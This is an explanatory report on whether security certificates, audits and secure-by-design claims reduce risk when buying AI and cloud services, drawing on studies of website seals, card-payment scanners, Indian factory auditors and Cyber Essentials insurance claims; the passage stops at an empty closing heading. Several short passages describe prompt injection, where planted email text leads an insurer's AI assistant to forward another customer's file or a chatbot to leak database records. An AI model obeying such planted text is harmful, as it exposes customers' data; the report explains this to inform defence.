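# Do security certifications and secure-by-design claims reduce risk in AI deployment?

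## What security certificates, attestations and design claims assert

A security assurance is a statement that gives a buyer grounds to trust a product the buyer cannot easily inspect. Companies that sell cloud computing and artificial intelligence publish many of them: certificates against international standards, accounting firms' reports, government approvals, messages signed by computer chips, and the companies' own claims about how they built their products. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), a policy paper from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presents assurance as a way both to measure whether an AI system deserves trust and to raise confidence so that more firms adopt AI. An assurance may raise confidence and close a sale without making a data leak less likely or less damaging.

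OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows five badges, for SOC 2, ISO 27001, ISO 27701, ISO 42001 and STAR Level One. Anthropic lists a similar set for its commercial products. OpenAI's badges rest on different kinds of work. Three are marked "Certified". The STAR badge is marked "Self-Assessment", although OpenAI's text beside it describes the products as "evaluated by" the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry body behind the scheme. OpenAI also states at the top of the page that its platforms are "built with your security and privacy in mind", a claim with no badge attached.

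### Five kinds of assurance

A *certificate* is a statement by an outside body that an organisation or product meets a published standard. The ones AI vendors display mostly concern management systems, meaning the policies, duties, risk reviews and records through which a company runs some part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 is the one for managing AI work, though it is less clear what the latter proves about the AI itself. The company under examination applies and pays the fees. *No Silver Bullet* (Asadi, Biering and colleagues, 2025), a study of Danish software suppliers, notes that the certificate lasts three years, after which the company needs a renewal audit. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, its ISO 27001 certificate documents that the company operates a conforming management system for its API (the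 interface through which other software calls its models), ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. This does not establish that nobody can break into those products.

A *SOC 2 report* is an accounting firm's opinion on a service company's own description of its security controls, which are specific safeguards such as installing patches promptly or requiring a second login factor. A Type I report covers a single date, and a Type II report covers a period. The service company chooses and pays the accounting firm, which creates a conflict of interest. A SOC 2 report has no set expiry date, but it becomes outdated. OpenAI's latest Type II report runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, so an insurer signing a policy in December 2026 has no auditor's opinion on the previous five months. Only customers with an account on OpenAI's portal can read the report, and everyone else sees only the badge.

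In the United States, government authorisation means *FedRAMP*, the programme that authorises cloud services for use by federal agencies. In July 2026, a FedRAMP authorization became a "FedRAMP Certification", according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. The Low, Moderate and High levels became classes B, C and D at the same time, with a new class A for providers working towards a higher class, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains. The cloud provider appears to pay the independent assessor, since FedRAMP (2026) proposed in January that providers report what their assessments cost. The assessor checks the provider's practices against FedRAMP's written rules, but no longer recommends for or against certification where FedRAMP runs the official assessment itself. The certification lasts as long as the provider meets continuing requirements,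 and an agency that wants to use the service must still make its own decision about the risk.

*Hardware attestation* is a message signed by a chip that lets a remote party learn which software a machine is running, without an auditor. It usually covers a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep data and code hidden even from the machine's operator. The chip maker builds in the signing key, the cloud operator buys the hardware and passes the cost on to customers, and the customer's software checks the signature and compares a digital fingerprint of the running code with the one it expects. The check identifies the code running at that moment but doesn't show whether the code has flaws.

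The last type is the vendor's own *design claim*. *Secure by design* is the claim that a product's structure removes a kind of weakness, so customers don't have to guard against it. *Secure by default* means that protection is on when the customer receives the product. The vendor issues the claim, no outsider has to examine it, and it stands until the vendor changes it. Some claims are much easier to check than others. "Built with your security and privacy in mind" doesn't rule out any specific practice, while OpenAI's statement that it does not train models on business customers' data by default is specific enough to put in a contract.

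### Scope

Every assurance has a *scope*, meaning the systems, dates and risks it covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products, with a tick for each of three frameworks that a product meets. Six products have all three ticks. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for running voice and chat agents, have two each. OpenAI's compliance with the payment-card standard covers only the parts of ChatGPT that support delegated payments.

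Assurances also differ in which layers of a single service they cover. The insurer's assistant runs in a data centre, on a cloud platform of servers, storage and accounts. The platform runs a model, which the claims staff use through an application. If the assistant can also open files, send email or approve payments, it is an agent as well. The table shows which layers each assurance usually covers, though a particular document may cover more or fewer.

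| Layer | Management-system certificate | SOC 2 report | FedRAMP | Hardware attestation | Design claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Yes, often the cloud company's own | Yes, often the cloud company's own | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Cloud platform | Yes | Yes | Yes | Software on the attested machine | Sometimes |
| Model | How the vendor manages and protects it | Who can reach it | Who can reach it | Which model file is running | Sometimes |
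| Application | If in scope | If in scope | If part of the certified service | If it runs inside the TEE | Often |
| Agent | The vendor's side only | The vendor's side only | The vendor's side only | Which code is running, not what it does | Often |

The lower rows matter most for AI. *Prompt injection* is text planted in material that an AI system reads, which the system obeys as an instruction. A claimant could hide such text in an email to make the assistant forward another customer's file. An auditor might correctly report that the vendor limits which employees can reach its servers, but that limit would not stop the assistant from forwarding the file.

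### Who is responsible for what

The buyer always does part of the security work, and the type of service determines how much. With software as a service, the insurer rents a finished application and the provider runs nearly everything beneath it. With platform as a service, the insurer builds its own application on the provider's model. With infrastructure as a service, the insurer rents machines and does the rest itself. Microsoft advises organisations to begin with finished applications because they require the least expertise from the customer. Under all three types of service, Microsoft leaves the customer responsible for usage policies, oversight, identity and devices.

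CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a proposal from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, applies this division of responsibility to one incident. An attacker uses prompt injection to make a customer-facing chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. CoSAI holds the model's maker accountable for the model's susceptibility to the attack and for documenting known weaknesses. The cloud or platform provider is responsible for the isolation that limits the spread of the damage. The application developer is responsible for the input checks and access limits that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is responsible for classifying that data, deciding what the chatbot could reach and having an incident plan.

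Elsewhere in the same framework, CoSAI lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP among the platform provider's duties. In this incident, those documents would therefore mostly describe the platform provider, whose job was containment. An application developer can also commission a SOC 2 report, and a careful buyer would ask for it, but no vendor's document covers the insurer's own decision to connect the database. *A Control-Driven Framework for Secure SaaS Onboarding in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) therefore separates two reviews. Before signing the contract, the buyer reads the vendor's SOC 2 and ISO documents and rates the risk. After signing, the buyer checks whether it has configured the product securely for its own use.

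### What buyers do with the documents

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered 2,112 British businesses, found that 11% required their suppliers to hold any certificate or accreditation, and 15% had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. When asked about buying software, 38% said security was not a major concern because they purchase from established companies, which suggests they rely on the seller's reputation where other buyers might rely on a certificate.

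Large firms, the customers that AI vendors target with security pages, behave differently. Among large businesses, 41% required certified suppliers, up from 21% a year earlier, and 48% reviewed immediate suppliers (the sample held only 155 large firms, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain). Requirements also vary by sector. ISC2's *The State of Supply Chain Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), from a professional association for security specialists, found that 87% of military organisations and contractors require compliance with standards such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same medium and large organisations over several years, found that they were more likely to stop assessing suppliers than to start.

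Surveys count requirements but don't show how buyers read the documents. The best evidence on that comes from 16 interviews that Asadi and colleagues held with people at small and medium Danish suppliers. One supplier lost a willing customer because the customer's data protection officer would not allow a purchase without SOC 2 or something similar. Another said some buyers stop asking questions during the sales pitch once they see a large auditor's name: "If PwC says it's OK, it's OK." Others reported more flexible clients, who accepted documents showing that a supplier followed ISO 27001 without holding the certificate. *Trust, Because You Can't Verify* (2024) describes similar flexibility at universities buying education software, which may ask for a SOC 2 report or a 300-question form but may also accept the vendor's self-assessment. These are small samples, and the Danish accounts are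 sellers' impressions of buyers, but both sources indicate that the same document can be required in one sale and optional in another.

### How an assurance could change risk

An assurance can lower risk by making the vendor improve its security. A medium-sized British business told DSIT's interviewers that certification had exposed gaps it would otherwise have missed. Some of the Danish suppliers, however, saw certification as bureaucracy that changed their internal processes with no evident value.

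A certificate or attestation can also help buyers choose better vendors, but only if it is harder or more expensive for careless vendors to get than for careful ones. If any vendor can buy one, a data protection officer who requires SOC 2 is only selecting vendors that can afford it.

A third possibility is that certificates make checking less work. Large clients send the Danish suppliers questionnaires of 75 to 300 questions, similar but never identical. When one supplier pushed back, it found that the client did not understand its own questions. Suppliers preferred a single certificate. This does save time, but it reduces risk only when somebody uses that time to check something the certificate does not cover, such as what the assistant can do with the claims database.

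A certification or security claim can also raise risk if it replaces checks the buyer would otherwise have made. FedRAMP writes that "far too many people" inside and outside government took an authorization to mean that the risk had been accepted on behalf of every federal agency, which was never the case. How much this matters depends on what the buyer would have done without the certification or claim. A firm that never reviews suppliers has no checks to drop. The danger is greater at large firms and agencies, whose security teams can ask suppliers difficult questions but now have a reason not to.

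### Treatment and selection

Firms that sell audits have a simple answer to whether certification works. A-LIGN's *The Business Case for Compliance* reports, from the audit firm's own survey of 500 security and compliance leaders, that organisations with major certifications suffer about 50% fewer breaches. Even if the respondents counted accurately, that figure compares two groups of firms that may have differed before any auditor arrived. Three quantities are needed to interpret it:

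- A is the average loss among certified firms.
- B is the average loss those same firms would have had without certification.
- C is the average loss among uncertified firms.

The comparison that surveys report is A − C, and it splits into two parts:

**A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)**

**Observed gap in losses = treatment effect on certified firms + selection effect**

The *treatment effect* is the change in loss that certification causes. The *selection effect* is the difference in loss that already existed between certified and uncertified firms before certification. "Loss" can mean either the chance of a breach or its cost, and a negative number means certified firms do better.

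If 5 in 100 certified firms have a breach in a year, against 10 in 100 uncertified ones, the observed gap is 5 per 100, a halving like A-LIGN's. If 9 in 100 of the certified firms would have had a breach without certification, then certification prevented 4 and selection accounts for the other 1. If only 5 would have had one, because the firms already employed good security staff, certification prevented none. The observed gap is the same in both cases. Nobody can observe how many certified firms would have had a breach without certification, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from the same firms before and after certification or from uncertified firms that resemble them closely.

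Selection can also hide a benefit. In DSIT's breaches survey, 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, against 42% of the smallest. Large businesses are also much more likely to hold Cyber Essentials, the British government-backed certificate for basic controls, so a raw comparison of breach rates could make the certificate look harmful. In DSIT's longitudinal survey, organisations that had suffered a damaging incident were more likely to improve their basic controls afterwards. If such organisations also seek certificates, the certified group will contain many that have already had a damaging incident.

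A badge that changes nothing at the vendor still helps the insurer choose a supplier if the vendors that hold it are safer. The overall gain is smaller, since total harm falls only if business moves from worse vendors to better ones or if worse vendors improve to keep it. The formula also leaves out the buyer's own losses, because it compares losses at certified and uncertified firms. If the insurer skips its own review because of a badge and then loses data through a badly configured assistant, that loss may never appear in the vendor's figures.

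## Three tests of paid certifiers: website seals, card-payment scans and factory audits

The selection effect can also make certified vendors the riskier group, if careless vendors want a certificate more than careful ones do and the certifier passes enough of them. Economists worked out decades ago when this happens. Researchers have since compared the verdicts of paid certifiers and auditors with independent measurements in three markets. The measurements covered how websites treated their users, the flaws in an online shop, and pollution from Indian factories.

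### When a badge is informative

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes markets, such as the one for used cars, in which sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers who can't tell a sound car from a bad one (a "lemon") offer a price that reflects average quality. Some owners of sound cars find that price too low and keep their cars, so the average quality falls and buyers lower their offers. This is *adverse selection*, in which the terms on offer attract the worse sellers. A cloud vendor that spends heavily on security is in a similar position to the owner of a sound car. Customers can't see the spending and won't pay extra for it, so the vendor wants a credible way to show it.

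The economist Michael Spence showed in the 1970s that a certificate can help buyers tell good sellers from weak ones only if the extra cost to weak sellers is high enough to keep them from applying. Suppose a security badge brings any vendor $50,000 in extra profit and the audit costs $30,000. A vendor with good security gains by applying. A vendor with poor security would lose money, because it would also need $60,000 of repairs to pass. If a lenient auditor passes both for $30,000, both apply, and buyers can't use the badge to tell them apart.

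Most audits presumably fall between these extremes. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 vendors, 20% are weak. Among the strong vendors, 40% apply for a certificate and 95% of those applicants pass. Weak vendors need the certificate more, so 80% of them apply, and 60% of those applicants pass.

| | Strong vendors | Weak vendors | Weak share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Applicants | 320 | 160 | 33% |
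| Certified | 304 | 96 | 24% |
| Not certified | 496 | 104 | 17% |

The audit in this example cuts the share of weak vendors from 33% of applicants to 24% of certificate holders, but a buyer who knew nothing else would still be safer choosing a vendor without a certificate.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, derived the general rule from Bayes' theorem. A certificate should raise a buyer's confidence only if

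**P(certified | trustworthy) > P(certified | untrustworthy)**

In the example, 38% of strong vendors are certified, compared with 48% of weak ones, so the condition fails. To reverse the result, the auditor would have to fail more than 52.5% of weak applicants instead of 40%. A certifier cannot show that its badge is informative just by publishing how many applicants it rejects, because whether the badge is informative also depends on who applies.

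How certifiers are paid affects how strict they are. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can hire a different one after a bad report, so an auditor may gain business from a reputation for leniency. Cloud computing has the same arrangement: Microsoft paid the assessors who examined its government cloud, and the fake-audit allegations against Delve, a compliance start-up, concern reports that its customers paid for.

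### Website seals

TRUSTe charged websites up to $7,999 a year for privacy seals, which they displayed on their registration and checkout pages. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with other sites among about half a million popular websites. He measured the sites' behavior using data from SiteAdvisor, whose automated systems gave each web form a fresh email address and counted the junk mail that followed. The systems also installed the programs each site offered and scanned for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

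Of the 924 TRUSTe members in the sample, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5% of uncertified sites. The gap remained when Edelman accounted for each site's traffic and type of web address, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests than simple pages.

TRUSTe's membership also appears to have worsened over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he assumed they had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them. His explanation is that the first members were reputable companies, and later applicants could profit from the reputation those companies had given the seal while users were slow to notice the change.

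TRUSTe's process was lenient enough to allow this. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments and had revoked two certificates in ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onwards and concluded that none required a member to change its practices. A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau (BBB) involved more checking, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. Edelman presents this as a modest success for stricter review, but the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, BBB-certified sites were estimated to be more likely to be untrustworthy than uncertified ones, but that difference was not significant either. BBB later closed the programme to new applicants.

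TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study. It wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. It also objected, with some justification, to using SiteAdvisor as a yardstick. A site could fail SiteAdvisor's tests without breaking TRUSTe's rules, which did not restrict how much email a site could send or what software it could offer. Edelman answers that users read a seal as a general sign of good conduct, whatever it covers.

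The claim that every applicant had to make changes is compatible with Edelman's result. TRUSTe may have improved each site it certified (a treatment effect) but attracted such poor applicants that its members were still worse than average. Edelman measured the observed gap and did not separate the two effects. The FTC (2015), the US consumer-protection regulator, settled a complaint alleging that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 promised annual reviews of sites it had already certified between 2006 and 2013.

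TRUSTe's successor, TrustArc, now sells a TRUSTe Responsible AI Certification that draws on the EU AI Act, ISO 42001 and other frameworks. Holders include a platform for building AI agents, according to destinationCRM's *Treasure Data Earns TrustArc Certification* (2025). Edelman's figures bear most directly on badges that rest on the applicant's own answers, such as the self-assessed STAR badge on OpenAI's security page. They are not evidence about the newer TRUSTe certificate, or about SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which an outside auditor examines the company. Repeating his comparison for AI vendors would require an independent measure of their security, which is much harder to collect than a count of junk mail.

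### Card-payment scans

Visa, Mastercard and three other card brands set security rules for shops through a joint body, the PCI Security Standards Council. Every quarter, an online shop fills in a questionnaire about itself and has a scanning company test its website from outside. Only large shops, roughly those with more than a million card transactions a year, may also need an on-site auditor.

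In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested the scanning companies by building a working online shop with 35 planted flaws. An outside scan could in principle detect 29 of these, and the industry's rules required a merchant to fix 26 of those before certification. The researchers used six scanning services, four of them on the council's approved list. After each service's first scan, they fixed only what it required, scanned again, and recorded which flaws remained when the shop passed.

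| Scanner | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws detected, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

All six services certified a shop that still had serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to strictness. The most expensive service used the same scanning technology as one that cost a sixth as much, and it left more flaws in place than the cheapest approved service. A bank that received only the certificate could not have told a shop with 7 remaining flaws from one with 25.

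Some of these failures were technical. None of the scanners found the SQL injection flaws in two login forms, which let an attacker send commands to the shop's database. Rahaman and colleagues then tried four general-purpose website scanners, and only one found either flaw. All six services did notice that the database was reachable from the open internet, which the council's guidelines treat as grounds for automatic failure. Four of them certified the shop anyway, which is harder to excuse. The researchers point out that a scanning company might earn more by being less strict, since merchants who keep failing may go elsewhere. Their experiment could not show whether that motive explains the four passes or whether the companies had set up their software badly.

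The researchers also checked 1,203 real shopping and payment sites, using 17 tests gentle enough for live systems. They found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have blocked certification. That figure overstates the danger, because the most common such flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which an attacker could exploit only by tampering with one of those scripts. More directly dangerous flaws were rarer: 14% of sites allowed sensitive information to travel unencrypted, 5% exposed a database port, and none had a default database password. Rahaman and colleagues assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, since banks require it, but did not confirm this for each site. They also had no comparison group of unscanned sites, so the survey cannot show whether scanning had made these sites safer.

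The council passed the paper to the companies that run its test sites for scanners, and told the researchers that it keeps changing the tests so that scanning companies cannot learn them. It also warns or removes scanning companies after customers complain.

The miss rates do not apply to SOC 2 or ISO audits, in which people examine internal records. Six of the planted flaws, such as storing customers' card security codes, were invisible from outside, and a merchant reports on such matters itself. A scanner could verify the answers to only 31 of the 340 questions in the most comprehensive questionnaire. Outside tests of an AI vendor are limited in a similar way, since they can establish that the connection to a model is encrypted but not which employees can read customers' prompts. Researchers could use the same method to study SOC 2 audits by setting up a small software company with known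 weaknesses, commissioning reports from several auditors and comparing what each one found.

### Factory audits

The two studies above show certifiers making mistakes, but neither changed how certifiers were hired or paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that did, run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with high pollution potential had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, which suggests that some auditors didn't take all the measurements.

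The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers picked each factory's auditor at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

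Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also made surprise visits to factories still under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of readings for particulates, a form of air pollution, were above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59%. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings (73%) fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

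The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the drop was not simply due to better auditors moving to the new system.

Factories under the new system also emitted less pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, than the others when surveyors took measurements about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which also faced the greatest risk of punishment, because the regulator closed factories or cut off their power mainly when readings were many times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively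 put the benefits at $7,300 per factory, against costs of $1,300.

This study has the strongest design of the three because random assignment removes the selection effect, but it is also the furthest from cloud computing. AI vendors hire and pay their auditors much as Gujarat's factories did, so the same temptation exists. However, pollution is easy to measure again ten days later, and a single regulator with the power to shut factories received every report. The 29% rate of false compliance therefore can't be used to estimate how many SOC 2 reports are wrong. The experiment shows that auditors who meet the formal requirements can still misreport on a large scale, and that the same audit firms can become much more honest when their incentives change.

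### Reputation, accreditation and liability

Certifiers reply that an auditor known for false reports should lose customers, its accreditation or a lawsuit, and that each of these threats gives it a reason to be honest even when the audited company pays. There is some evidence for each.

In *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues compared 17 audit firms working under Gujarat's old system. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, but a few were close to accurate. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of accuracy was associated with 12% higher audit fees, although with so few firms this could be chance. Factories that hired the more accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that cleaner factories hired honest auditors to signal their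 cleanliness to the regulator, much as Spence's condition would predict.

Honest auditors could therefore make a living, but they did not drive out the others. The regulator's head told the researchers that it knew which auditors to believe, so a good reputation had value. Buyers of cloud and AI services seldom see different auditors' work side by side, and they may stop asking questions once they see a large firm's name, as some customers of the Danish suppliers did. Large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal than Gujarat's small ones. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they cite recent American financial history to argue that this is not enough without oversight.

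Accreditation sets a useful but low minimum. In the card-payment test, the four approved scanners left between 7 and 18 flaws, while the two unapproved ones left 20 and 25, though Rahaman and colleagues caution that six scanners are too few to show that approval caused the difference. Gujarat's old system had strict rules for auditors. It required technical qualifications, renewed each audit team's certification every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row and threatened to strike off those who filed false reports. Auditors still routinely filed false reports, and few people checked their readings.

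Liability was weak in the two online cases. TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications, and Edelman proposed making certifiers liable for negligence. When the FTC acted against TRUSTe, the company paid $200,000, less than $200 for each annual review it had allegedly skipped. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted that the order did not address what should happen to the companies holding the seals. In the card industry, Rahaman and colleagues found no direct legal penalty for answering the self-assessment questionnaire untruthfully, although a card brand may fine a merchant if a breach follows.

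### What the Gujarat result implies for reform

Duflo and colleagues tested their four changes as a package, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Surprise checks do little if a factory can still choose a lenient auditor, and higher fees do little without checks, since an auditor could keep the extra money or hand it back to the client. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but that comparison was not randomised. A reform that only made companies change auditors every few years would copy a rule that Gujarat already had.

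For cloud and AI vendors, the nearest equivalent would be a fund, financed by vendors or their large customers, that assigns auditors and pays them a fixed fee. A second team would then repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. Some security controls would suit this well, such as whether staff accounts require a second login factor or whether former employees still have access. It would be harder to recheck whether managers had reviewed risks properly over the past year, since the only evidence may be the records the first auditor saw.

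More accurate reports would also help only if readers acted on them. Gujarat's dirtiest factories cut their pollution because the regulator punished extreme readings, while factories just over the limit had less to fear and changed little. If a customer's purchasing department checks only that a SOC 2 report exists, a vendor loses nothing when an honest auditor reports many failed tests.

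## Cyber Essentials and insurance claims among certified firms

Edelman, Rahaman and Duflo each checked whether certifiers' verdicts were accurate, but none measured what certified firms lost to attackers. Insurance records can help here because a claim usually involves a documented loss. The British government says that organisations with its Cyber Essentials certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance.

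### Five controls at two levels

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, designed Cyber Essentials to stop attacks that come over the internet and use publicly known tools. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* brochure traces the scheme to GCHQ's investigations of attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable, but their techniques were ordinary, and GCHQ judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped them:

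- Firewalls filter traffic between the internet and the organisation's network.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers to leave attackers fewer ways in.
- Security update management means fixing known flaws in software.
- User access control limits who can reach data and services.
- Malware protection finds and disables malicious software.

The certificate has two levels, and both last a year. For the basic level, the organisation answers a questionnaire, which a board member signs and an outside assessor marks. This starts at £320 plus tax, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* web page. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Hinton (2026), in *AI Didn't Create The UK's Cyber Weaknesses. It Revealed Them*, reports that 47,661 basic and 15,646 Plus certificates were issued in the year to August 2026. CyberSmart, a security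 vendor, estimates in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) that about 52% of large employers hold a certificate, compared with 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of micro firms.

The NCSC's brochure gives a failure rate of 1.1% at the basic level, after four consecutive years of decline. Applicants can read the questions in advance and fix problems before they apply, so the low rate doesn't prove that the assessment is lax. But with so few rejections, most of any difference between certified and uncertified firms must come from which firms apply or what they fix in order to pass. The failure rate may rise, because some answers now fail an applicant automatically under the tougher rules that Kehoe (2026) describes in *Avoiding the auto-fail under cyber essentials' new rules*.

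The attacks that Cyber Essentials is meant to stop are still common. Hinton reports that the NCSC found 88% of incidents at large organisations began through phishing, misuse of valid accounts, remote-access services, or flaws in public-facing applications. Installing updates does not stop prompt injection, although strict access control would limit which files a hijacked AI assistant could forward.

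### Where the 92% comes from

IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, reported the figure in September 2024 in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. A month later, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the cyber security minister, Clark, cited it as proof that the scheme improves security. Clark attributed it to "insurance data" without naming the insurer. The data may come from the free insurance that IASME arranges for certified firms. British organisations with a turnover under £20 million get this cover automatically if they certify the whole organisation.

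Earlier official figures were lower. NCSC's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) said certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim, and the next year's review put the reduction in claims at 80%. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) says the 80% came from comparing claims made in 2022 by certified organisations with those made by uncertified organisations that had the same insurance policy. The 92% presumably repeats this comparison with later claims, but neither Clark nor the NCSC's brochure describes the method.

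Comparing holders of the same policy makes sense because the same events count as claims in both groups. But if this was the policy that comes with certification, small certified firms received it automatically, while uncertified firms had to buy it. Firms that expect trouble are more likely to buy insurance, so Akerlof's adverse selection would again make the uncertified group look worse. Some certified firms may also forget that they are insured and never claim. This is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because the scheme's users rated the insurance 6.6 out of 10 in DSIT's evaluation, which suggests that many of them knew about it.

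The free policy also covers a narrow range of losses. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* page lists a £25,000 limit and an exclusion for money stolen electronically or through cyber fraud. If a criminal tricks a certified firm into paying a false invoice, the loss probably won't appear among the claims on this policy. If most firms in the certified group have the free policy, the 92% describes small organisations and would be weak evidence about a large cloud or AI vendor.

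Neither Clark nor the NCSC's brochure gives the number of policies or claims, or mentions adjusting for firms' size, industry or earlier security. These omissions matter more because the figure rose from 60% to 92% in about two years while the five controls stayed the same. Certification may have become more effective, the kinds of firms in each group may have changed, or there may have been so few claims that a few more or less would change the percentage a lot.

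Officials have claimed more than the figure can support. The NCSC has presented 92% fewer claims as "92% more resilient". In January 2026 a minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the scheme was "shown to reduce the likelihood" of a claim by 92%, which is a causal claim. The government has no incident data of its own to support this. A month earlier, in *Cybercrime*, Narayan (2025) had said that the government knew which organisations were certified but not whether they had reported an incident. In an older answer, republished by the parliamentary tracking website Parallel Parliament, the government said that it did not hold the number of insurance payouts either.

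No newer comparison seems to have replaced the 92% figure. Muncaster (2026) found that the government was still using it in September 2026, in *Cyber Essentials Has Record Year but Takeup Remains Low*. Hinton notes that the NCSC's 84-page annual review for 2026 doesn't mention insurance.

In the one other official success story, St James's Place, a large British pensions and life insurance company, asked its network of more than 2,800 independent businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents since. Because the company asked the whole network, this result depends less on which firms chose to apply. But there was no similar network to compare it with, only the same network before and after, and the company may have changed other things at the same time. The NCSC's brochure doesn't give the number of incidents or the dates.

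### How much selection could explain

A simple example shows how a useless certificate could still produce a large gap in claims. Suppose careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 5%, and certification changes nothing. Careful firms are more interested in certification, so they make up 90% of certified firms and 30% of uncertified ones. The claim rates are then:

**Certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%**

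**Uncertified: 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 5% = 3.8%**

Firms with Cyber Essentials certification make 63% fewer insurance claims, a slightly larger reduction than the NCSC's first figure, although the certificate itself has not prevented any claims. The table compares this case with two others.

| | Certified claim rate | Uncertified claim rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect; 90% and 30% careful | 1.4% | 3.8% | 63% |
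| No effect; 100% and 0% careful | 1.0% | 5.0% | 80% |
| Certification prevents 78% of claims; 90% and 30% careful | 0.3% | 3.8% | 92% |

If careless firms claim five times as often as careful ones, selection alone can't produce a gap of more than 80%, and it reaches 80% only if every certified firm is careful and every uncertified firm is careless. A 92% gap means that uncertified firms claim 12.5 times as often as certified ones. For selection alone to produce that gap, the two groups would have to differ much more before certification. If 90% of certified firms and 30% of uncertified firms are careful, the gap stays below 86% however often careless firms claim, so making careless firms riskier wouldn't be enough by itself.

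If the insurer counted correctly, selection alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 92% figure. But even in the last row, where certification prevents most of the certified firms' claims, selection accounts for 2.4 of the 3.5 percentage points between the groups. Selection could be strong among the smallest firms, since few of them get certified. Nearly three quarters of the basic certificates in Muncaster's figures were renewals, so firms that tried the scheme and dropped out would also have left the certified group.

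The government could get a much better estimate. For firms that held a policy throughout, the insurer could compare claims before and after certification with those of similar firms that never certified. DSIT could try a similar comparison in its longitudinal survey. DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026) announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized firms, and free certification for some suppliers of large companies. If officials offered the free places to randomly chosen suppliers first and to the rest a year later, they could compare the two groups without a selection effect, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat.

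### What certified firms believe

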